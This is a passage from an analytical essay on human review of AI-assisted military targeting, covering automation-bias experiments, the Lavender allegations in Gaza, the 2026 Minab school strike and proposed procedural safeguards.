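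Arkin's argument and the critics' both change when the decision moves to a headquarters. An approver far from the fighting already lacks the strongest reason for fear, so replacing him with a machine would gain less than replacing a rifleman. He can still be exhausted, angry, or determined to find what he expects. Salinas (2024) argues in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* that fear and fatigue also restrain combat. A database can keep supplying targets all night, when a tired army would have to stop.

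Dispassion can therefore prevent the crimes that Arkin describes without preventing those that worry Renic and Schwarz; the people who invented the body count, for example, were not acting in rage.

### Civilians that data can reveal

A record can also improve judgement by what it omits. In one experiment Heller cites, American military cadets saw faces and then had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or a tool. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. An approver whose record shows no face or clothing cannot make that mistake directly. But the people who labelled the training pictures may already have made it, in which case the score will reflect their mistake.

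Data can reveal civilians whom a person would miss. Renic and Schwarz, though they argue against autonomous weapons, cite research by Larry Lewis which found that human misidentification caused close to half of all civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital there and killed dozens of people. According to one account that Heller retells, they took the hospital's distinctive arches as a sign of a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region. A record that listed the building as a hospital, or showed other arches in town, could have given them a reason to stop.

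Software might also have flagged the child on the Kabul video before the launch. Such a warning gives an approver another fact to weigh, and he can act on it in seconds. Marta Bo, a legal scholar, fears that decision-support systems hamper their users by shaping their choices. Heller replies that a system enables its users if it helps them avoid hitting civilians. He also points out that people sometimes ignore accurate advice from machines, as an approver would if he dismissed a correct warning about a child.

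How much a system reveals depends on what its owners use it to find. The phone data that locate a suspect could also show that twelve people are sleeping in a house listed as empty, but only if someone has set the software to look for them. Small children do not carry phones, so the approver would have to treat twelve as a minimum.

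## What human review adds and when it becomes a formality

An armed force that uses targeting software can usually say truthfully that a person reviews every target. But the reviewer might spend a few seconds confirming that a form is complete or several days finding out who lives in a house.

### Three tasks called review

A *form check* confirms that the record is complete. For the brick workshop, the reviewer would see that the record contains coordinates, a category, a casualty estimate and a lawyer's signature. This can catch a dangerous slip, such as coordinates in the wrong district, but it would not reveal that the crates hold roof tiles.

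In an *evidence check*, the reviewer establishes whether the record is true by going back to the drone video and the intercepted radio call, and preferably to evidence the software did not use. A reviewer who looks at the same picture the software used, with a red box already drawn around the truck, may well repeat the software's mistake.

A *strike review* asks whether the attack should happen even if everything in the record is true. Only this task amounts to ethical deliberation.

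| Task | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form check | Seconds | The record | To send back an incomplete record |
| Evidence check | Seconds for a vehicle, days for a person's role | The material behind the record, and ideally a separate source | To hold the target until answers arrive |
| Strike review | Minutes if the facts are settled, longer if colleagues disagree | Who would die, what the target can do, what waiting would cost | To refuse, so that the strike stops |

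Doing one of these well does not make up for skipping another. A staff could prove that the men in the workshop are fighters without asking whether to wait until the conscripts have left. An approver could also think hard about a strike and still get it wrong because nobody had told him about the people inside, as may have happened in West Mosul.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, mainly threatens the evidence check. The most direct test on future officers is *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten more with either 10 or 7 seconds to look. In most rounds, the cadet then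 received an opinion, right or wrong at random, from a supposed teammate described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken the same test three years earlier.

In the easier rounds, people could check the aircraft's features against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in the total where the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

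Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. Their data give little support for exposure to AI as an explanation, because familiarity with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after the analysis adjusted for which group a person belonged to. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians, who barely did better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores should correct for some of this difference, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

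The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and it can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, disregarded the ship's combat system when it correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In their experiment, both groups kept their own answer after correct advice from the AI in about 45% of the easier trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people who were already right, so it probably overstates how often people rejected help they needed.

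The test and the civilian data came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found that people with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. These figures count every change, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how readily people defer, not how often they are misled.

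People in that study deferred to other people as well. A human analyst changed more minds than an algorithm when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but the algorithm changed more when the adviser was described as still in training. The cadets hardly distinguished between human and algorithmic advisers, but they switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one in training. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but an officer who has heard an exaggerated account of a system's testing will trust it too much.

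Two experiments on decisions to kill found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial pictures in quick succession, each for about two thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers warned them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, and in fact it agreed or disagreed at random.

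| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed, the online group was less accurate than random guessing. Participants changed their minds less often when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, so they were harder to persuade to kill than to hold fire. This is somewhat reassuring, but the robot still persuaded many of them to fire.

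These percentages are not directly comparable with the West Point ones, because Holbrook's team counted only cases in which the robot disagreed. The tasks also differed. A cadet in an easier round could check the tail against a guide, whereas a participant in the missile experiment had to remember a briefly shown picture. If that explains part of the gap, an approver who sees only a bare record is more like the missile participant, and showing him the drone video might help more than warning him about automation bias. Holbrook and colleagues stress, however, that their task did not resemble military procedure.

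Better software may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has correctly agreed with a system five hundred times in a row has little reason to look hard at the next case.

People may be more guarded when a machine advises them on what is right. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot reported following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives. These self-reports are weak evidence, since people often fail to notice what has influenced them.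 Even if the participants were right about themselves, software can influence a strike review without offering moral advice. An approver who would never take a computer's advice on whom to kill may still accept its identification of the man in the house as a fighter, which can make the decision look easy.

### The Lavender testimony

The best-known allegations that human review was a formality concern the first weeks of Israel's war in Gaza, after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to produce targets. They described software called Lavender that gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone above a chosen score became a potential target. The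 officers said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, most of them supposedly junior militants.

In earlier wars, officers marked a few dozen senior commanders for attack at home, after cross-checking the evidence on each. According to the officers, about two weeks into this war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked a particular man. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he had "zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice suggested a mistake. If the voice was a man's, B. could approve the target, subject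 to a check on expected civilian deaths.

If B.'s description is accurate, he was right about the check. He said that the most common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, all of whom would have sounded male. Listening to a voice is an evidence check of sorts, since it examines the evidence behind the record, but this one tested only whether the speaker was male, so it could not detect the most common mistake.

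The 10% error rate is less reliable than it sounds. It applied to the cut-off score in use when staff took the sample, and B. said they lowered the cut-off on days when they ran short of targets. At the lower cut-off, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defence workers. The rate also depends on who counts as Hamas. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have led the software to mark more people like them.

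Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that verification was worth an officer's time for a senior commander, but that in war nobody can investigate every junior militant. In one respect, though, the case for verification is stronger for junior targets. A misidentified man loses as much whatever rank he is assigned, but the attacker gains much less from killing a real private than a real general, so there is less to justify the risk of a mistake. B., who had lost people himself, made the better argument that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving reviewer might have approved more wrong targets than the software proposed. But by B.'s account, superiors were shouting for more targets and the staff responded by lowering the score needed to mark someone as a target, so anger can still affect the results through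 whoever sets that score.

The officers also said that the army set a limit in advance on how many civilians a strike on any junior militant could kill, which was 15 or 20 for much of the early war. If so, the strike review had largely disappeared as well. The staff checked that the expected civilian deaths were within the limit, but nobody had to judge whether killing that particular militant justified them.

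### The denial and what has come out since

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system described is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that nobody is eligible for attack merely because they appear in it. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that expected harm and military advantage must be assessed individually.

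Both accounts may be partly true, because practice can differ from directives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds them partly compatible, since both describe software that gathers data and a person who acts on it. The dispute is over whether an analyst really examined the target after the software's initial assessment. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

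One part of the denial is hard to reconcile with the army's earlier statements. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which the Israeli press reported at the time, the head of a military AI centre described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of missile squads, and that people made the final decisions. The army may have stopped using that system, or may define its terms so narrowly that the denial is literally true.

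The testimony has weaknesses too. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save munitions. Others said that the army gave general approval to use the lists about two weeks into the war, when, by his account, the bombing was over or nearly over. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, write in a footnote that the account of decisions made within seconds was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the reviewers were not careless, but the commanders would have to explain why they accepted that level.

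*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. That is still the case, and later publications have mostly added legal argument. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which finds that Lavender violates the laws of war. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. According to a summary by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, his article repeats the figures of 37,000 people, one error in ten and 20 seconds, and adds that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone killed after the software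 had flagged them. If so, those records could not show how often Lavender was wrong.

More than two years after the first report, there is detailed testimony from a few insiders, a flat official denial, and no public record of how long anyone spent checking a target. It is reasonable to believe that some officers made checks as cursory as those B. described, but how many did so, and for how long, is still unknown.

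### Quick agreement

The American targeter who told Katrina Manson about clicking "accept, accept, accept" may have been doing something quite different from B., though their accounts sound much alike. He was agreeing with Maven's detections, and a detection can be as simple as a label on a vehicle. A reviewer can confirm that label in a second, but could not establish from the picture, however long he looked, that the men inside were fighters. The targeter's speed alone does not show whether he was careless. To judge that, we would need to know what he was accepting and who looked at the target next.

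### A thousand proposals

A review can be worth having even if it misses some errors, but a careful one can also reject many sound proposals. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer who judges each case correctly 80% of the time catches 80 of the wrong proposals but also rejects 180 of the 900 sound ones. A hurried reviewer catches 20 wrong proposals and rejects 18 sound ones.

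| | No review | Hurried reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 0 | 18 | 180 |
| Strikes approved | 1,000 | 962 | 740 |
| Mistaken strikes | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Mistakes among approved strikes | 10% | 8.3% | 2.7% |

The careful reviewer prevents 60 more mistaken strikes than the hurried one but loses 162 more genuine targets. If a mistaken strike kills four people on average, careful review saves 240 lives. To cancel that out, the lost targets would have to kill about one and a half people each. Launchers that are about to fire might do so, but junior militants asleep at home probably would not. The comparison also slightly understates the benefit of careful review, because strikes on genuine targets kill bystanders too, and some of them would live if those strikes didn't happen.

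Counting correct decisions gives a very different result. Of the 1,000 decisions, 900 are right with no review and only 800 with the careful reviewer. She disagrees with the software in 260 cases, and the software is right in 180 of them. A headquarters that scored its staff on how often they were right would therefore teach them to always defer to the software, and a reviewer who did so could cite her accuracy in her defense.

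Her disagreement is still valuable. Before she looks, a proposal has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If she objects, the chance is nearly one in three, which is far too high for most strikes. Someone should then look again, without assuming that either she or the software is right. Using her objection to prompt this second look, instead of treating it as a final rejection, only delays strikes on most of the 180 sound targets, though a mobile launcher may be gone by then.

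All this assumes that her errors are unrelated to the software's. If she sees only what the software saw, she will tend to miss the same cases, and her agreement will add much less than the table suggests.

### What a low rejection rate can show

Journalists and investigators often ask how many proposals a reviewer rejects. That number depends on how many mistakes the software makes as well as on how good the review is. In the example, the hurried reviewer rejects 3.8% and the careful one 26%, so the worse review does have the lower rate. But if better software made only 30 mistakes in 1,000 proposals, a reviewer who caught every one and rejected nothing else would reject just 3%, less than the hurried reviewer.

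The rejection rate can also be low because analysts have already discarded the doubtful cases, in which case the approver may properly approve nearly everything he sees. Nor does a high rejection rate prove that the review is good. Someone who rejected 260 of the 1,000 proposals at random would have the same rate as the careful reviewer but would catch only about 26 of the 100 mistakes.

The rejection rate is more informative once the number of mistakes is known. A reviewer who rejects 38 proposals cannot have caught more than 38 errors, so if 100 were wrong, at least 62 got through. Likewise, if one in ten of Lavender's targets was wrong and the voice check stopped only one target in fifty, at least four fifths of the mistakes got past it. To learn how many errors a review catches, a headquarters has to find out which proposals were wrong, for instance by planting known errors among them.

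### The moral crumple zone

After a mistaken strike, investigators will find the approver's name on the record. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warns that a person who had little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

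One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people aboard. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had been relying on automation that left them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment. Elish objects that a verdict of human error can end the inquiry before anyone has asked who designed the task, though she does not claim that people in such a position are always innocent.

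An approver can be in a similar position when their signature counts as human control but they have too little time or information to exercise any. Blaming automation bias can add to the problem, because the phrase suggests a fault in the reviewer's mind. Kahn and colleagues argue at the end of their study that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions made higher up.

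Whether it is fair to blame an approver for missing an error depends first on whether a competent person could have found it with the same time, information and authority. An approver who had an hour, the drone video and the authority to refuse, but approved without checking, can blame no one else. An officer with 20 seconds and a recording of a man's voice could not have discovered that the phone had changed hands. It would also be unfair to blame the careful reviewer for each of the 20 mistakes she misses, provided that she looked properly.

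An officer who could not have caught a particular error may still be to blame for continuing to approve targets. B. knew that about one target in ten was wrong and that his check would not reveal which, but he went on approving dozens a day, and each approval helped to kill someone. How much blame he deserves depends on what he could have done instead. He could have objected to a superior or asked for another post, even if somebody else would then have taken his place, as the sergeant took Graves's. If his approval also certified that he had verified the evidence, that certification was false, and he was responsible for it whether or not the target was correct.

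A low-ranking officer can still have considerable control. Another of Abraham's sources said that he once added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes. He said nobody had ordered him to, and that he did it because the number of attacks had fallen that day. He told Abraham that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, of a kind that people at high levels did not make. He would be a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he had real power over whether those people lived. His superiors share the blame for letting an officer of his rank make that choice alone.

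Elish's idea also applies only if somebody gets blamed. That has rarely happened in Gaza, according to TRT Haber's summary of Ben Daniel's article. By August 2026 the Israeli military had examined about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had been brought before a court.

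## The Minab school strike

American cruise missiles hit the elementary school in Minab on the morning of 28 February 2026, as the war against Iran began. The people who planned the strike were working quickly and from far away, and they knew the building mainly as an entry in a database, though several of them had a chance to review it. The United States began a formal investigation in March and has apparently still not published the result.

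### The school and its dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the morning of the strike in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. It was a school day, and the sky was clear. When staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40, they called parents to pick up their children. One father collected his son and offered a ride to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. About ten minutes after driving off with his son, he heard the explosions.

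Airwars made the most careful count, identifying 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff members and five parents. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a figure of 156, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media settled on 168. Some early reports gave higher figures. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported at least 175 dead, and ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reported 168 students and 14 teachers dead, probably mistaking the total death toll for the number of students.

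### Where the account comes from

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times. Its main sources are unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and could share only some of what they knew. They described many small errors that added up, with no single catastrophic decision. The officials had direct knowledge of the inquiry, but they chose what to disclose, and their account could protect anyone who had made a large error. Outsiders cannot check it against the Pentagon's report until that report is published.

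The inquiry is administrative, so it can recommend discipline but does not prosecute anyone. Hegseth said that a general from outside Central Command would lead it. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* draws on a study of more than 200 earlier such inquiries. The study found that the military relied mainly on its own records and rarely spoke to survivors. That approach would be especially unhelpful here because one of the military's records was wrong.

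### The wall, the note and the old picture

Anyone with access to commercial satellite images can check the first part of the account. The school and base once shared a compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to CNN reporting cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Bloomberg reports that the walls were finished by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

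The American record still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, Central Command took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Newer data would have exposed the mistake and was easy to find. Anyone living in Minab could have corrected the record, and Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

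The evidence for the next failure is weaker. Officials told Bloomberg that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which targeting staff used. An official told the AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier. The two news organisations may have spoken to the same person. Their accounts differ on what the analyst knew, which matters because a note that the building was a school would have been a reason to take it off the target list, and not just to look again, as a note about new walls would have been. Zee News adds that the building came up for review again in later years, but that the main record did not change.

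The analyst who wrote the 2019 note needed either a way to reach the people who used the database or the power to suspend the target until someone addressed the doubt. More time would not have helped, since seven years went by.

The third failure concerns satellite imagery. According to The Free Press Journal, The New York Times found that targeting staff used imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling because the school's walls and playground markings were already there seven years before the strike. The imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse to show these features, or staff who expected a naval base may have seen them and not recognised a school. New imagery would solve the first two problems, but the last would require a different person to review the images.

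### Hours cut to minutes

In past wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Officials from the inquiry told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The importance of this change depends on what staff used to do in those hours. The officials mention assessing how each target served the operation's objectives. Someone could spend hours assessing how a naval facility fitted the plan to cripple Iran's navy without learning that the facility was now a school.

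CNN's sources made a more serious claim about time: analysts could not update all the target information before the strikes began. If so, haste did contribute, because a check was missed for lack of time. Albergotti's sources said that people would normally review each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours, but they were describing common practice and did not claim to know what happened at Central Command. They also thought that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones.

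That comparison need not have taken long, since the hypothetical 100 reviewers could spend 48 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in one working day. The building was a fixed target that had been there for years, and the United States chose the date of the attack. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste in an emergency.

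Extra time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for new facts. According to The Free Press Journal, the investigators found that staff were highly confident the site was a Guard facility. In July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter in which he described the school as being on "lists of verified targets". An approver who spent a whole evening on this record might have thought hard about whether to spare the sailors he expected to kill, as Orwell spared the man holding up his trousers, but he would have had no reason to think about children.

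Because of the false record, the staff also didn't know about the school, so nobody had to face a moral choice. Had they known, they could have taken the school off the list and still attacked the base. They would then have had to decide whether to bomb a base beside a full school on a Saturday morning, or wait until the children had gone home and risk losing surprise. Reasonable commanders might disagree about that.

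### What staff expected of Maven

Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told Bloomberg, though it is unclear why they expected this. The site went into Maven with its old label, alongside other candidates, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Nothing published so far indicates that the software malfunctioned, and it may have worked as designed on a false record.

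Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, and added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir's denial addresses who had to maintain the records, but does not explain why experienced staff believed the software was checking them. The company has since added such checks to Maven, so they were at least feasible.

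Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the human analysts who built the target list over many years. They say the analysts missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, and that AI probably would not have made the same error. They may well be right about who made the original mistake. But Albergotti was writing six months before Bloomberg's report, in which officials described another human failing. People had relied on software to do a job it did not do. Software that compared images might have found the school, but this does not excuse Central Command for assuming that Maven was already comparing them.

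Most experiments on automation bias give people a wrong answer and count how many accept it. At Minab, staff instead seem to have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance, because they believed Maven would have alerted them to a problem. More time would have made little difference to anyone who believed this. They needed someone to tell them what Maven did and did not check.

### The reviewer nobody asked

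The officials said that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and commanders had also decided not to involve it in planning. Such a review was customary but not required.

A civilian protection team might have caught the error. According to Michigan Public (2026), these teams help to confirm that targets are military and report whether many civilians live nearby. A person who starts by asking who uses a neighbourhood is more likely to find a school than one who starts with a list of naval facilities. Bloomberg nonetheless considers it unclear whether the team's checks would have been enough. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the AP that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date and that the staff cuts stopped the work of updating it. A reviewer who checked only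 that list might not have found the school.

An extra reviewer helps little unless they check separate evidence. Suppose each of five reviewers would catch half of all errors. If they use separate evidence, an error gets past all five about once in 32 cases. If all five read the same false record, the fifth will catch almost nothing the first missed. Several specialists normally review a target before an American strike, but at Minab they all seem to have relied on the same mistaken label.

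### Who could have stopped it

No published account describes anyone who wanted to halt the strike and was overruled. On the day of the strike, the problem seems to have been more that people lacked a reason to refuse than that they lacked the power.

Distance probably made such a reason harder to find. A cruise missile's launch crew fires at coordinates and cannot see the building, so the crew had no equivalent of a pilot's last look at a lighted bakery window. A camera overhead might have shown the children waiting for their parents, but it is unclear whether one was available on the first morning of a war, or whether anyone could still have diverted the missiles. More time was hardly needed, since a few minutes of live video and someone with the authority to call off the attack might have been enough.

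### The war crimes finding and the American response

On 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by carrying out an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission concluded American forces had aimed at the school building itself, after failing to verify what it was, and rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. The mission based its whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters, on 73 interviews, satellite images, videos and expert advice, according to the Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission is not a court, and reasonable grounds are a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

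The mission called the failure "beyond mere negligence". It found that American forces had been reckless because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and attacked anyway. That finding is hard to reconcile with the staff's high confidence that the site was military. Recklessness ordinarily means knowingly taking a risk, whereas a person who sincerely believes that a school is a naval base may only be careless.

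Both findings could be true if commanders had the knowledge. A commander who knew that analysts had not updated all the records would also have known that some targets were probably wrong, though not which ones. If one record in 200 was out of date in a way that mattered, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five such mistakes. Commanders can argue that every long target list contains errors and that the law cannot forbid all large campaigns for that reason. This argument is reasonable when checking is difficult or the enemy is about to fire, but much weaker when a recent satellite image would have shown a playground. Nobody has yet shown publicly what the commanders knew about the state of their records.

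The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and a White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". President Trump first blamed Iran, although weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). In May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Two months later Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

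The military also delayed a separate intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold back the main report until after the November midterm elections, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. After the 2021 Kabul strike, it had admitted its mistake in less than a month. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions that would force the Pentagon to hand over the findings. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik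 is a Russian state outlet, and its article summarizes an Iranian state broadcast.

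## Procedures that could protect deliberation

A recent photograph or a question from a civilian-harm specialist might have kept the Minab school off the target list, but no procedure required anyone to look or ask. Several safeguards could make such checks mandatory. A useful safeguard gives decision-makers at least one thing deliberation requires: accurate facts, real alternatives, time, or the power to refuse. Armed forces have published few tests of these safeguards, so some of the evidence comes from medicine and psychology.

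### Making time

To protect time for deliberation, a headquarters can make fixed targets wait by default. Each joins a slow queue unless a named officer writes down what the force would lose by waiting and when it would lose it. The ICRC cites US Army guidance from 2016 that treats "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Waiting can work even when troops are under fire. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired general Houston Cantwell recalls escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when fighters in a town opened fire on it. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings they were firing from, but he held off because the fire seemed to be hitting nobody. Fifteen minutes later, a gunship destroyed the firing positions with less risk to the neighbours.

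The default causes delay. David Deptula says planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, which he blames on rules demanding certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The default also has no effect if officers call everything urgent. Staff can test for this by checking a week later how many "urgent" buildings have changed. If nine out of ten look the same, officers have probably been using the label to skip the queue.

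Limiting the number of targets per reviewer also protects time for deliberation. A limit of 20 in an eight-hour shift allows an average of 24 minutes per target. Similarly, American regulations allow a technician who screens cervical smears for cancer to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and require at least eight hours for that many. Congress acted after newspapers reported that overworked laboratories were missing cancers. The limit came with other reforms, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

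Limiting each reviewer to 20 targets a day would require more staff. With two people reviewing each target, the Iran campaign's later pace of up to 500 targets a day would need 50 reviewers. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, and 10,000 would need 1,000 reviewers. He adds that many of those targets, such as a general in a deep bunker, would have no civilians nearby. Such targets would need less review, but someone would still have to establish that no civilians live there.

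Commanders can turn a limit of 20 into a quota that everyone must meet. To prevent this, the rule on smears forbids laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target.

### Fresh facts and separate judgements

Expiry dates on intelligence would require analysts to check it again. Each fact in a target's record would show when someone last observed it and how long it stays valid. A factory's coordinates may stay valid for years, its use for a month, and the number of people inside for an hour. Once a fact expired, nobody could approve the strike until an analyst renewed it. This would help keep the intelligence accurate. The strike at Minab and the strikes on Gaza homes that families had moved into show the need for it. Renewing 5,000 stored targets every 30 days would require about 167 checks a day. At 48 minutes each, they would occupy about 17 people working eight-hour days.

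A warning that staff can ignore is much weaker than a block. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that American targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two said commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the school strike. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. If commanders may override an expired date, they should at least have to sign their names and give a reason. Only a new observation of the target, not an edit to its record, should reset the date.

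A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes by checking the same evidence without knowing what the first decided, and a third can settle disagreements. England's breast screening programme has two people read each X-ray. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018) studied a year of results for about 805,000 women and found that 9% of the cancers were spotted only by the second reader. Settling disagreements also reduced false alarms, since the programme recalled 4.1% of women for further tests, while the first readers alone would have recalled 4.8%. Some clinics let the second reader see the first opinion, so the study does not show how much hiding it helps.

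Double review takes roughly twice the reviewing time. It also loses much of its value if the second reviewer sees only approved targets and therefore knows the first reviewer's decision. Including some rejected targets would solve this. Both reviewers can still make the same mistake if they rely on one false record, as the staff at Minab apparently did.

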